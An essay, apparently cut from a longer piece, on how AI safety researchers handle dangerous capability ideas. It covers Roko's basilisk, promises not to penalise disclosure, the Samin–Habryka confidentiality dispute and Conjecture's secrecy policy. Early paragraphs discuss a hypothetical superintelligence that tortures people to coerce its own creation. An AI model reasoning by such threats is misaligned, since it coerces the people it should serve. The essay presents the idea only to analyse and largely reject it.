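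In 2014, the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk and the magazine Slate called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky replied to the comic on Reddit, where moderators removed his comment under a rule about being nice and later restored it. A member in *Todays xkcd*, LessWrong's thread about the comic, thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had censored discussion of it for years. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, the idea helped start the relationship between Musk and the musician Grimes.

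The story also changed as it spread. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* attributes the sentence about nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critical commentary on fears of superintelligence, quotes Slate as reporting that several LessWrong users had nightmares and came to the point of breakdown, but Roko's sentence mentioned one person. Slate may have known of others, but readers found this hard to check after Yudkowsky deleted the thread.

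Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He said he had never believed Roko's version of the argument, but was shocked that Roko, thinking he had found an idea that would get people tortured for knowing it, had promptly posted it on the internet. Yudkowsky feared that somebody might repair the argument, and he saw no reason to leave it up because nobody stood to gain from reading it. He regretted not making clear that he thought Roko was wrong. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reports that he also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

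This account fits Yudkowsky's 2010 comment fairly well. He already doubted that anyone knew enough to put themselves in danger. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do extremely evil things, and he did not say that the argument was wrong as it stood, so readers could reasonably conclude that he took the basilisk seriously.

### What one case can show

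Yudkowsky wanted fewer people to think about the basilisk, but far more ended up doing so, probably partly because of his public rebuke. Readers learned from it that LessWrong's founder thought the idea dangerous, which made them curious and frightened at least one of them. It also gave journalists a memorable outburst to quote. LessWrong concludes that anyone holding a serious information hazard should be careful about suppressing it visibly, and cites Bostrom's advice that "in many cases, the best response is no response".

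But the rebuke, the deletion and the ban came at almost the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the publicity each one caused. The ban probably did more to spread mistakes about the argument, because it silenced the people best able to correct them. A private message asking Roko to take the post down would have avoided the spectacle, but it might not have persuaded him.

The basilisk might have become famous even if Yudkowsky had ignored it. It involves torture, a vengeful machine and a threat to the reader, and LessWrong compares its appeal to that of creepypasta, horror stories shared online. Successful deletions are also much harder to find than failed ones, because nobody writes about a dangerous post that was removed without anyone noticing. LessWrong's history calls the episode isolated and unusual, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from it.

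There are good reasons to think the idea was not dangerous, though its fame does not settle the question. Once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did earlier would use resources and could not change the past. Some theories of rational choice allow an agent to carry out such a threat anyway, but Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that the person under threat would need very detailed knowledge of the AI, which nobody on Earth had. The AI would also do better if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. Yudkowsky said he was holding back further objections in case the ones he had given had a flaw.

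If Roko's argument fails, it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because his definition covers only true information. The argument still distressed some people. In any case, the supposed danger was to people who read it, whereas the cheaper training method would endanger people who never hear of it. The episode is therefore better evidence of how people react to a public rebuke than of how much harm a capability insight does when it spreads.

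Yudkowsky had declared Crocker's rules eleven years before he shouted at Roko in 2010. Even if he still followed them, they would not have helped Roko much, because they would only have stopped Yudkowsky from complaining about rudeness, and Roko hadn't been rude. Yudkowsky said he was angry because Roko had published something that Roko himself thought could hurt people, and the rules did not require Yudkowsky to stay calm about that.

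## The promise that nobody will regret telling you something

The researcher with the cheaper training method wants to know that her listener won't take offence easily, and that he won't penalise her later for asking whether the method is dangerous. The clearest written promise of this kind is on the public profile of Gurkenglas, a LessWrong member who has posted about AI and mathematics since at least 2018 and offers free help with other people's maths. He declares Crocker's rules, then adds, "I try to not make people regret telling me things."

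Under this promise, people can ask him whether their posts would give AI labs dangerous ideas, and he expects this to be safe. People who fear that he will write such a post himself can also tell him, and he will try not to let their worry make the post more likely, even if he disagrees with them. He says this will be easier if they don't spell out the worry when they first get in touch.

Gurkenglas "tries" and "expects", so he states an intention and predicts his own behaviour, but guarantees neither. "Regret" also covers more than punishment. Suppose the researcher tells him about her method, and it gives him an even better idea, which he publishes. She would regret telling him, even if he was perfectly kind to her. His promise to people who worry about his posts is meant for cases like this, where a message could cause the harm its sender wanted to prevent.

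He promises that if someone tells him she is worried about his posts, he will try to be no more likely to publish than if she had kept quiet. He may still disagree with her, and he may still publish a post that he would have written anyway, so she has no veto. The promise is hard to check because nobody can observe what he would have done without her message. If he publishes something on the subject two months later, she can't tell whether she gave him the idea, and he may not know either.

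### Warning someone without giving him the idea

Suppose a blogger writes about making the training of neural networks more stable. A reader notices that two of his posts together suggest a way to make training much cheaper, but he hasn't seen the connection. If she asks him not to combine the post from March with the one from June, she gives him the idea. She may also provoke him into publishing it. He might find the fear silly and write a rebuttal explaining what she was afraid of and why it wouldn't work, or he might publish the idea because he dislikes being told what not to write.

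She could instead write, "I'm worried about where some of your posts on training could lead. Can we talk before you publish the next one?" He would then know roughly which subject to be careful with, and they could decide together how much more he needs to hear.

How vague the reader's warning should be depends on how many subjects the blogger covers. A warning about "your posts" is too broad to act on if he covers ten subjects, but if he covers only one, he could work out where to look from it. Conjecture's 2022 secrecy policy treated even small hints as a danger. Its examples of information that employees should presume hazardous include the mere fact that the company is interested in a known technique for training networks faster. Gurkenglas's request has a more personal reason, which is that a curious person finds it hard not to think about a problem once somebody has described it. A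 sensible compromise is for the reader to name the broadest subject that still lets the blogger avoid the harm, and to offer to look at his drafts on it.

People who work on biological risks give similar advice. In *How to disclose a new x-risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread about threats to humanity's survival, the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis invited anyone with a concern to contact him and recommended leaving particular details out of the first message. A member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, asked people to keep sensitive details out of an online contact form and offered to follow up by phone or another more secure method. They were mainly guarding against leaks, while Gurkenglas is also guarding against his own curiosity. Holding back the details until a follow-up helps with both.

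### How common the promise is

Lewis came close to a similar promise. He expected that he and other specialists would far rather have someone "pester" them with a mistaken worry than see a serious one spread because somebody was too nervous to ask. That encourages people to ask, but it doesn't tell them what will happen if the answer is embarrassing or the idea turns out to be reckless.

Crocker's rules are easier to find without the promise about regret. On the Effective Altruism Forum, mariushobbhahn, the founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, subscribes to them in his profile and doesn't mention regret. Nobody seems to have counted the people who have made either commitment. The person who started the *How far to take it?* thread asked whether there was a list of people who had declared Crocker's rules, and there doesn't appear to be one. The promise about regret is even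 harder to count, because it has no settled name to search for and some people may keep it without announcing it.

Gurkenglas's combination of the two therefore looks unusual. Because it is one person's pledge, it gives the researcher no reason to expect the same treatment from other LessWrong members.

### What counts as a penalty

A penalty is anything the listener does because of a disclosure that leaves the person who made it worse off. Suppose the researcher emails a senior colleague about her training method. He could lose his temper, as Yudkowsky did with Roko. He could be pleasant to her but tell his friends she is reckless. He could stop inviting her to workshops, turn her down for a job, complain to her employer or threaten legal action. He could also use what she told him, for example by publishing the method under his own name.

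Anger is the easiest of these for her to notice, and often the least harmful. A lost invitation can do her far more harm, and she may never learn why she wasn't invited.

Crocker's rules protect a speaker from blame for being rude, while the promise protects her from being penalised for what she discloses. Suppose a researcher writes to a colleague, "Your lab's training setup is stupid. Mine needs a fifth of the compute. Would I be mad to post it?" If he has declared only Crocker's rules, he can't blame her for "stupid", but he could still warn her employer that she is working on something dangerous. If he has made only the promise, he may ask her to be more civil, but he may not penalise her for having the idea or for asking about it.

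People declare Crocker's rules for their own benefit. A promise not to penalise disclosure mainly helps the person who speaks and the strangers whom a bad post would have harmed, though the person who makes the promise may also learn more.

Some of what she might regret is not a penalty. If the colleague convinces her that the method is too dangerous to publish, she loses a paper, but he hasn't penalised her. A change in his opinion of her is harder to classify. If her email shows that she misread her own results, he will probably think less of her as an experimenter and can't help that, though he can decide how to act on it. A reasonable rule is that he may judge the quality of her experiments as he would if he had read them in a journal, but may not hold it against her that she had a dangerous idea or asked about one. He should tell people this rule in advance.

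Most people who ask about a possibly dangerous idea will turn out to have a harmless one. The penalty they are most likely to face is embarrassment when an expert replies that everybody tried it years ago. A listener who scorns harmless ideas will also discourage people from sharing dangerous ones, even if he responds to those gently.

### Why a nervous writer posts without asking

A small fear of a bad reaction can stop a writer from asking someone to check her draft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the check is worth 2 to her, for the reassurance and a few corrections. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the checker will react badly, which would do her 30 units of harm. Her expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6, three times what she would gain from the check, so she posts without asking.

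Suppose that 100 writers are in her position and that 10 of their drafts are harmful. If nobody asks, all 10 harmful drafts are published. If everybody asks and the checkers stop 70% of the harmful drafts, only 3 are published. So if fear of a bad reaction keeps all the writers from asking, 7 more harmful drafts are published.

The writer has correctly added up the effects on herself, but most of the harm from a bad post falls on other people. If each harmful post does 1,000 units of harm to others, then a check prevents 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 70 units on average. She skips the check to avoid a net loss of 4 units to herself.

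A promise not to penalise her helps by lowering her 20% estimate of the chance of a bad reaction. She will ask once that estimate is below about 6.7%, because the expected loss is then below 2. The checker therefore doesn't need a perfect record. If she only half believes him and lowers her estimate to 10%, the expected loss is still 3, and she still posts without asking. An anonymous form like the one in *I declare Crocker's Rules today* would help her, as long as her draft doesn't reveal who she is.

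Her 20% estimate may also be too high. McCombs School of Business' *The (Wrong) Reason We Keep Secrets* describes experiments in which people who revealed a negative secret expected harsher judgement than they received. If the writer's real risk is 5%, her expected loss is only 1.5, and she should ask even without a promise. However, listeners may judge someone more harshly for sharing an idea that could endanger others than for revealing a secret about themselves.

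The numbers change more if fear makes some writers, say half, drop their drafts instead of posting them. Without the promise, only 50 drafts then appear, 5 of them harmful. With it, all 100 writers ask and 3 harmful drafts appear, so the promise prevents 2 harmful posts instead of 7. It also doubles the number of harmless posts from 45 to 90, provided the checkers don't stop any harmless drafts by mistake.

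If more than 70% of frightened writers would have kept quiet without the promise, fewer than 3 harmful drafts would have appeared, and making the promise would increase the number of harmful posts. This could easily happen, since a person too nervous to send one email may also be too nervous to publish. The promise helps most with writers who fear a particular checker but not the public, and who would otherwise post without asking.

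### Why the promise has to come first

A listener who wants to hear about dangerous ideas before they spread has good reason to seem friendly until a researcher emails him one. Once he has read her email, he has what he wanted, and punishing her may now benefit him. He could publicly call her irresponsible to make himself look responsible, scare others away from similar research, or use the idea himself. If she foresees this, his earlier friendliness will not reassure her.

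A promise made in advance helps if he would lose something by breaking it. Suppose he would gain 5 by punishing her, and four more people will each bring him a question worth 3 if they trust him. If word gets out that he broke his promise, he gains 5 and loses 12. If he expects only one more question, he loses just 3, and his conscience is his only reason to keep his word. Conjecture relied on reputation in a similar way. It wrote that organisations could trust each other mostly because they knew that anyone who leaked an agreed secret would ruin their own reputation, and it judged this deterrent strong enough in a field as small as AI alignment.

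Reputation is less effective at enforcing this promise than many others. To complain that a listener punished her, the researcher may have to reveal that she had a dangerous idea, and perhaps what it was. This makes it harder for the people he treats worst to warn others about him.

A public argument in November 2025 showed what can happen when people don't settle the terms of a disclosure beforehand. Samin (2025), in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, criticised the organisation that runs LessWrong and its head, Oliver Habryka. Samin had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping to help the two coordinate. He then messaged Habryka asking him not to act on the information for any other purpose. A week later Habryka replied, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works."

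Samin argued that a smart enough person can choose not to use information in ways that make others regret sharing it. He thought people should aspire to be so trustworthy that even their enemies would be no worse off for having dealt with them. Gurkenglas volunteers a similar promise, whereas Samin expected this behaviour by default from somebody at the centre of the community.

Habryka replied in the comments on the post, now called *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, that many of its claims were false. He understood the request as barring him from ever using the information against the other group's interests, which was far more demanding than keeping a secret. He wrote that he would accept conditions set after he had been told something if he would have agreed to them in advance. Otherwise he would use his own judgement or expect something in return. Samin said Habryka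 had already told some people. Habryka said he had been treating the information as sensitive and didn't think he had done anything with it that would upset Samin.

Samin and Habryka disagreed less about timing than their tone suggests. Samin's model of good conduct was a character in *planecrash*, online fiction by Yudkowsky, and he conceded that even this character would have sighed and told him to ask first. Habryka was right to resist a promise that someone else tried to impose on him after the fact. If people could be bound just by being told something, anyone could restrict a rival by sending an email. But Samin's mistake is easy to make, because people often realise how sensitive something is only after they have said it. Habryka's test, whether he would have agreed beforehand, gives them some protection, but they have to guess what he would have agreed to, whereas a public promise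 like Gurkenglas's lets them know in advance.

An early copy of Samin's post had a score of −60 on LessWrong. The post also attacked Lightcone's spending, its taste in design and its willingness to host AI companies, so we can't infer from the votes what readers thought about the promise. Still, the dispute makes it hard to claim that LessWrong has an agreed rule.

### Whether forgiveness makes people careless

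One objection is that people will take less care to avoid dangerous ideas if nobody holds such ideas against them. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences.

In the invented example, 10 harmful posts appear without the promise and 3 appear with it. If drafts stay as risky as before, 3 in every 100 will be harmful and get past the checkers. The promise would have to raise the number of drafts to about 333 (10 ÷ 0.03) to cancel the gain. It is hard to believe that three times as many people would write about dangerous ideas just because a few checkers had promised not to hold it against them.

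The margin shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions, however. Each row of the table starts from the same 100 drafts and changes one thing.

| Change to the example | Harmful posts without the promise | Harmful posts with it | Drafts at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 333 |
| Checkers stop only 30% of harmful drafts | 10 | 7 | 143 |
| Only half the writers ask, despite the promise | 10 | 6.5 | 154 |
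| Half the writers would otherwise have kept quiet | 5 | 3 | 167 |
| Checkers can read only 100 drafts, and the rest appear unread | 10 | 3 | 170 |
| Half of any additional drafts are harmful | 10 | 3 | 147 |

An increase of about 50% is much easier to imagine than a threefold one, and several of these changes could happen together. The objection is therefore weak if checkers are good and have enough time, and stronger otherwise.

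There is still some reason to expect a modest increase. The economists Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018) describe a related problem in companies, where a research department may hide bad news about a product for fear that managers will close the project or cut its funding. They note that an obvious and widely recommended remedy is to reward whoever brings the bad news. In the example, a reward of 5 would also persuade the writer to ask, since she would gain 7 from asking and expect to lose 6. But people could then earn 5 by thinking up something dangerous to ask about. A promise not to penalise them doesn't create that incentive, because someone without a dangerous idea is just as well off as someone who has one and asks.

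Writers are more likely to become careless by relying on the checker to think about danger for them. With 100 drafts, the harmful share would have to rise from 10% to a third before the promise made things worse. A checker can discourage this reliance by asking each writer what she thinks could go wrong before he reads her draft.

### Forgiving a question and forgiving a post

The objection is much stronger against forgiving reckless publication. When the researcher asks one checker whether her method is dangerous, only one more person knows about it, and she can still decide to keep it quiet. She has also done what the checker hoped she would. If she posts it without asking anyone, the harm may be impossible to undo, and letting her off would remove one of the few selfish reasons other writers have to ask first.

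Suppose another writer isn't afraid of checkers but finds them a nuisance, and counts waiting for an answer as a loss of 1. If nobody minds what he posts, he won't bother to ask. If he would lose 20 in reputation for a harmful post that he never had checked, then posting a draft with a 10% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 2, and he would rather ask. A community can assure the nervous writer that nobody will punish her for asking and still penalise the impatient one for harmful posts he didn't have checked, as long as it doesn't also punish writers who asked, followed the advice and did harm anyway because the checker was wrong.

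Whether a message is a private question depends on who can read it, not on its wording. If she posts "Is it dangerous to say that this trick cuts training costs by 80%?" on a public forum, she has published it, and emailing it to forty acquaintances comes close. Emailing it to one trusted person is asking a private question, although she would do better to leave the trick out until he agrees to hear it.

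Conjecture is one of the few organisations to have put a similar distinction in writing. Under its policy, anyone who intentionally leaked hazardous information about AI capabilities would be dismissed immediately, including senior leaders. The policy treated mistakes differently and encouraged employees to report them as quickly as possible. Nobody would lose their job for raising a concern in good faith, unless they had shared something in a particularly egregious way. Conjecture's infohazard coordinator would decide whether a leak was intentional, and everyone who already knew the secret could see how he reached his decision.

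This is narrower than Gurkenglas's promise, since it protects employees against dismissal but not against anger, a bad reference or a missed promotion. The exception also weakens it, because an employee who has let slip something very dangerous may well wonder whether her mistake was egregious, and she is the person the company most needs to hear from quickly.

### Confessions, repeat offenders and threats

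Suppose the researcher posts her method online, realises the next day how much computation it could save, and tells a listener who has promised not to make her regret it. If he punishes her for this, the next person in her position will say nothing and hope that nobody notices, while readers keep making copies. If he would have seen the post anyway, he can respond as he would have without her message, which leaves her no worse off for telling him.

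But if he would never have found out otherwise, any penalty would make her worse off for telling him. A strict version of the promise then requires him not to penalise her, which seems unfair to people whose carelessness is easier to spot. The promise is probably still worth it, because without it he would not have known and the post would have stayed up. He can still insist that she take it down and help limit the damage, since the aim is to reduce the harm rather than punish her.

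People who ask repeatedly are harder to deal with. Someone who asks about ten harmless drafts a year has done nothing wrong, but a checker who is short of time can limit how many he reads, provided he sets the same limit for everyone. If a writer asks about three drafts, is told each time that the draft is dangerous, and publishes all three anyway, the checker may hold the publications against her. He may also stop advising her, because his advice achieves nothing.

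But her questions also prove that she knew the risk. If he treats her more harshly for that than someone who published the same three posts without asking, he teaches reckless writers not to ask, so that they can plead ignorance later. To keep the promise, he would have to ignore what her questions revealed about her. He could do that without being soft on her if he treated failing to ask at least as severely as asking and ignoring the answer.

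A threat doesn't deserve this protection. Someone might write to a checker, "Pay me or I'll post this tomorrow". If the checker had promised never to make anyone regret telling him anything, he couldn't report the threat without breaking his word. Gurkenglas only says that he tries, which leaves him some room for exceptions. A firmer promise would need to exclude threats explicitly before anyone makes one, because people who hear of an exception only after the checker has used it can't tell it from a broken promise.

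## What a listener may do with what they were told

Suppose the researcher tells a colleague about her cheaper training method. He is kind about it and thinks no worse of her, but he might still describe the method to a friend at an AI company, or use it to finish a rival project before she finishes hers. If she let slip that another research group plans to move into this area, he might warn that group's main donor against the plan. Using her method to finish first would break a promise not to penalise her. Talking to the friend or the donor might not, because it could leave her no worse off.

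She may therefore expect three different things of him:

1. that he won't repeat what she told him
2. that he won't use it against her
3. that he won't use it against somebody else, such as the other group

A speaker who says "keep this between us" is often asking the listener not to repeat the idea, not to use it against her, and not to put it to dangerous use. He can break any one of these requests and keep the others. If he asks a discreet statistician to check her figures, he repeats the information without hurting anyone. If he uses her method to win a grant that she also applied for, he hurts her without revealing what she said. If he trains large models himself, he could do much of the damage she fears without telling anyone.

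### What each duty costs the listener

Raemon, who works on LessWrong, argued in *Can you keep this confidential?* that keeping a secret takes more effort than many people assume. Raemon used to blurt out private information before remembering that it was private, and needed several years of deliberate practice to improve. Friends would ask for secrecy in a tone that made it hard to refuse, or announce that something was confidential and then say it without waiting for an answer. Organisations promised to keep complaints confidential but had never checked, when hiring, whether their staff could keep secrets. Raemon had almost never heard anyone give a track record, such as ten secrets received and two leaked. Raemon also admitted leaking at least one important secret.

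People also mean different things by "secret". Some expect the listener never to repeat it, and others only want him to keep quiet until a controversy has passed. Raemon's default offer is to make a modest effort to keep the secret's R0 below one. In epidemiology, R0 is the average number of people each infected person infects. If everyone who hears a secret tells 0.5 other people on average, about two people will eventually know it, counting the first listener. At 0.8 about five will know it, and above 1 it can keep spreading. Five is usually fine for gossip, but with a capability insight one of the five may work at an AI company. Raemon considers anything beyond the default a favour and wants people who ask for it to realise that. Most people are content with the weaker standard until the secret does more damage than they expected, and then they judge the listener by the stricter one.

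Keeping secrets gets harder as they accumulate. In the discussion after Raemon's talk on the subject, a participant, jacobjacob, pointed out that someone with ten or a hundred small secrets has to check every sentence against all of them before saying it. Ben Pace, another member of the LessWrong team, was much more willing to agree to keep a secret for three months than for four years. Raemon knew of at least two people who kept separate mental pictures of what they knew publicly and what they knew privately, and spoke from only one at a time, but Raemon had not managed to do this.

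When asked to keep a secret, one reader of the post lists the ways it is likely to leak. For example, a three-year-old who can already read asks about phrases on the screen, and the reader won't lie about whether a secret exists. The list helps the person asking decide whether to share the secret, which a simple "yes" wouldn't do.

Not using information against the teller is in some ways easier than keeping it secret. The listener can talk about it as long as the teller doesn't suffer, and he knows whom he has to protect and can ask her what would hurt. But he gives up whatever he could have gained at her expense, which may be nothing if they never compete and a good deal if they are after the same grant.

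A promise to protect a third party is usually the most burdensome. The listener takes on a duty to someone who is absent, whose interests he may not know, and who may be his rival. One commenter under *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* had sometimes promised not to use information against an adversary, but generally negotiated the terms carefully beforehand. The commenter had agreed to such terms after the fact only twice, both times for good friends and with exceptions. Usually, the commenter would promise at most not to use the information against the teller.

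### Who decides whether an idea is dangerous

If the researcher tells her colleague that she is ill, he will probably accept that she decides who else knows. If she tells him that her training method is dangerous, she is making a claim about the world, and he may think she is wrong. He may then feel free to mention the method to others, or even to publish a post explaining why nobody should worry about it.

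A LessWrong member proposed that the person who told you about a possible exfohazard should decide whether it may spread, even if you think it is harmless. The reason given is that AI safety researchers disagree widely about where the danger lies. Suppose ten researchers each hold a different view and one is roughly right, but nobody knows which. If they all repeat whatever seems harmless to them, the other nine may spread what the one who is right was worried about. If she foresees this, she will confide only in people who already share her view, and researchers who disagree will stop learning from each other.

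The rule still lets you talk about anything you already knew or later find out for yourself. Otherwise, a stranger could oblige you never to mention birds again by declaring them an exfohazard. Under the rule, telling you about an idea makes you no more likely to spread it than you were before, which is close to what Gurkenglas promises people who worry about his posts.

One reader objected that the rule seemed to give the most worried person a veto over everybody. On that reading, if Bob thinks Alice's research is dangerous, everyone Alice has told about it must keep quiet, and some people think nearly everything is dangerous. Another reader replied, and the author agreed, that the rule covers only what the worried person told you. Alice decides whether others may discuss her research, so if she is happy for a colleague to discuss her method, Bob can't forbid it, even if he has seen the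 draft.

That answers the objection, but the worried person still has a veto, though a smaller one, and she may be wrong. Her colleague can try to change her mind, but if he fails, he can't publish a rebuttal that gives the idea away. This does little harm if the idea is trivial. If the idea would greatly help other safety researchers, her mistake could do a lot of harm, and the rule gives her colleague no way to appeal.

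The reader who had objected admitted misreading the rule and restated it in terms of time. You should keep quiet about something until the date you would have learned it without the worried person. If the colleague would have found the method himself within a week, the researcher can ask him for only a week's silence. Another commenter would extend this to things you knew but hadn't noticed were important. If the colleague had read about the method in an old paper years ago and forgotten it, he should keep quiet about its importance for as long as he would otherwise have overlooked it. This deals with what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

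It is hard to apply, though, because he has to guess what he would have discovered if she had never spoken to him. The author conceded that her message might nudge him, without his quite noticing, towards research in which he "independently" discovers her method three months later. It would help if, before she explained the idea, he wrote down what he was already working on, so they could check the note if they later disagreed.

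The author also conceded that a listener could use the idea to speed up his own AI research, which a duty of silence doesn't prevent. The rule is still one member's proposal, though the reader who had objected endorsed it once the misunderstanding was cleared up. That reader and another commenter both thought it followed from the ordinary rule for secrets, that you don't pass on what someone tells you if they wouldn't want you to.

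### The dispute over a third party's plans

The argument between Samin and Habryka in November 2025 was mostly about the duty to a third party. Samin told Habryka another group's plans and then asked him to use them only to cooperate with that group. Samin thought this was a smaller request than secrecy. Habryka thought it was much larger, because a person can keep a secret and still make plans based on it.

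A listener with no objection to the group would have given up almost nothing by agreeing. But by Samin's own account, Habryka disliked the group and did not want it to gain power, so he would have given up a good deal.

Habryka also doubted that he could keep such a promise. If he ended up in conflict with the group, he would plan with everything he knew, and he could not ignore one fact. In the thread under *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin replied that he had never asked for that. It would have been enough for Habryka to keep the information within his team and not try to use it against the group. Habryka accepted that there might be a difference between using a fact and knowing it, but found the difference too unclear to promise anything about. Could he put the fact in his private notes or in a weekly memo on his organisation's plans, or make a flashcard to remember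 it?

Habryka could have kept Samin's narrower version, a promise not to tell anyone for the purpose of hurting the group, and he would have known whether he was keeping it. But Samin put the request in several ways, and a person who takes promises seriously will want to know which one he is making. In his first message, Samin ruled out acting on the information at all except to cooperate, while in a later one he ruled out only uses designed to hurt the group.

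Habryka described an imaginary conversation to explain why he wouldn't promise. A colleague is wondering how urgently they should back a project, and Habryka mentions that the group may be about to enter the same field. They decide to go ahead with a critical post they had already been considering, and to tell somebody at another organisation who might be writing something similar. *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* records that Samin took this example to mean Habryka would use the information to hurt the group if he got the chance, and that Habryka repeatedly denied it. Habryka said he was only declining to promise that he would never use the information in a way that hurt the group.

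A commenter compared the misunderstanding to the logical error of confusing "there is a case in which I would share this" with "I would share this in every case". The distinction is sound, but it didn't settle the argument. Samin answered that in the imaginary conversation Habryka shared the information in order to hurt the group. Habryka answered that nobody in that conversation was trying to harm anyone. As far as Samin knew, no opportunity to use the information against the group arose, and Habryka did talk to the group. The thread documents no harm to the group, so they were arguing about a promise that Habryka had refused to make.

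Habryka's remaining complaint was about timing. If Samin had asked first, Habryka would have refused and Samin would have kept the plans to himself, which Habryka would have preferred. Asking afterwards took away his chance to refuse. A commenter asked what Habryka would have wanted in return for agreeing late. Elsewhere in the thread, Habryka had written that he might have kept the matter private if Samin had recognised the burden and owed him "a really small favor", though he doubted that this would have worked with Samin. Samin replied that it would have. He had offered nothing because he thought Habryka objected to secrets on principle. But the favour would have secured only Habryka's silence, not a promise to put the group's interests ahead of his own plans.

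Habryka objects to secrecy in general, though he also keeps secrets. He wrote that constraints on sharing information were very bad for society, and blamed them for most of the major failures in his circles in recent years. Pace, a colleague, confirmed that Habryka kept many secrets from him, including some that nobody had explicitly called secret. Samin agreed that people must be free to expose wrongdoing, but wanted to treat that differently from revealing an innocent plan that others could spoil if they heard of it too early.

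The teller and the listener may disagree about which plans are innocent. Samin thought the group's plans would help everyone involved, while Habryka, according to Samin, thought it would be bad for the group to gain influence. Under the rule for exfohazards, the teller's judgement would prevail. That is easier to defend when the danger is to the whole world than when the teller is protecting the listener's rival, whose plans the listener may have good reason to oppose.

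### What a listener gains by being safe to tell

Samin had appealed to *planecrash*, so a commenter called Vaniver, who had also read it, discussed the decision theory. In fiction of this kind, a god can adopt a policy of never using anything it is told against the person who told it. Even someone plotting to assassinate the god could show it the plan and ask for changes that would suit them both. Vaniver thought that such a policy required agreement in advance and that people should rarely agree to it. People can't easily wall off part of their minds as fictional gods can, and information is less useful to them if they may not use it against an enemy.

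Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of information is worth 2 to a listener who has promised not to use it against anyone. The burden of keeping the promise is 0.1 for a god and 4 for a person. The god should accept the information, but the person would end up 2 worse off by accepting it.

Vaniver warned that this reasoning was incomplete because it includes only one of the ways a policy can be beneficial. People may also tell a trustworthy listener more in future. If keeping the promise leads people to tell him more, and that is worth 3 to him, he gains 1 overall and should accept. Joern Stoehler, another commenter under Samin's post, gave some reason to count this benefit. He said he was now a tiny bit more wary of talking in front of Habryka, because he might blurt out something harmful and have no easy way to fix the mistake. Habryka replied that nobody should conclude much from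 one refused request.

A listener who grants every late request gives people no reason to ask him first. Habryka said his policy on late requests was meant to keep him from being easy to exploit. Stoehler thought that refusing was plausibly better than agreeing without compensation, but that it might be better still for the listener to agree in return for compensation. The teller would learn not to repeat the mistake, and the listener would keep his reputation as someone people can talk to. This seems the best option for somebody who has said too much, provided she has something to offer and the listener is willing to say what he would accept. Habryka sometimes makes a more limited promise instead, such as to discuss the matter only with his team or his partner and not to post it online.

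David Joshua Sartor agreed that the promise Habryka described was too restrictive and proposed a weaker one: "Don't make my helping you have been a bad idea for me." This allows the listener to repeat the information and plan with it, as long as the teller doesn't end up worse off than if she had kept quiet. In the example of the cheaper training method, the colleague could use what he learned about small models in his own work, but not to publish before her.

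Samin said this was what he had meant all along. The weaker formula can also protect a third party, if the teller cares about that party. Samin wanted the other group to succeed, so if Habryka had used the information to hurt them, telling him would have been a bad idea from Samin's point of view. The more people the teller cares about, the more the formula restricts the listener, and a teller who cares about the whole world could ask for almost as much as under the stronger one.

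Habryka called the formula a good baseline to aspire to, but he disputed the word "helping". He felt that Samin had left him worse off by telling him, and he saw no reason to compensate Samin for any loss when he had not been compensated himself. Simon Lermen said that hearing a secret can hurt because it may force the listener to act or to conceal something, and can make it awkward to deal with certain people without lying to them. If Habryka is right that an unwanted secret isn't help, the formula protects someone who volunteers information less than someone whom the listener invited to share it. A colleague who has offered to check drafts for dangerous ideas, for example, has little reason to complain that a researcher burdened him by sending him a draft.

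The listener and the teller might also disagree about whether the teller is worse off. A later commenter on *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* reasoned that a perfectly trustworthy listener would accept the teller's view of this, but conceded that this might be far too restrictive for humans, even in an easy case.

### Conjecture's written rules

An organisation can settle some of these questions before anybody tells it anything. Conjecture tried to do this in its 2022 secrecy policy, which covers ideas that would make AI more capable but not information that would merely embarrass the company. The policy started from the premise that trust doesn't scale. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, and their chances are independent, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will. At 99% each, the chance is still only 74%. The number of people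 who hear a secret therefore matters a great deal. On the same assumption of independence, a secret shared with five people who are each 95% reliable has a 77% chance of staying secret.

The policy sorts projects, and occasionally single ideas, into three classes.

| Class | Who may know | Who must agree to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list, who may include outsiders | Everyone on the project and the company's infohazard coordinator, to make it private |
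| Private | Groups named on a written list, such as the staff of two organisations | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outside advisers, to make it public |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, since it is already open |

Closing a project is easier than opening one. Any employee can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator must justify refusing. Someone who wants to make an existing project secret must persuade the coordinator and usually the project leader, and be careful not to draw attention to the project.

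Suppose the researcher brought her training method to Conjecture and joined a secret project on it. She could stop the company from making it private or public by withholding her agreement, much as she could under the LessWrong rule. She would have less control over who else joined the project. Any member can propose a new person, and if another member objects, the coordinator decides. He can also veto a person all the members want.

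She would have no such control over what Conjecture did with the method. The policy covers leaks and sets no limit on the company's own use of a secret. One of its examples of a hazard is outsiders learning that the company has used a known technique to train networks faster, but it leaves open whether the company should have used the technique. A researcher who fears faster AI development from any source would need a separate promise about how the company would use what she told it.

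The policy also advises an employee in a position like Samin's, who shares a dangerous idea in conversation and realises it just afterwards. He should speak to the project leader and the coordinator, and decide with them what to do, before going back to the people he told. This delay is sensible because rushing back to say "please forget the part about training costs" would tell his listeners which part mattered. Conjecture set no general rule for what to ask of the listeners because it thought these situations varied too much.

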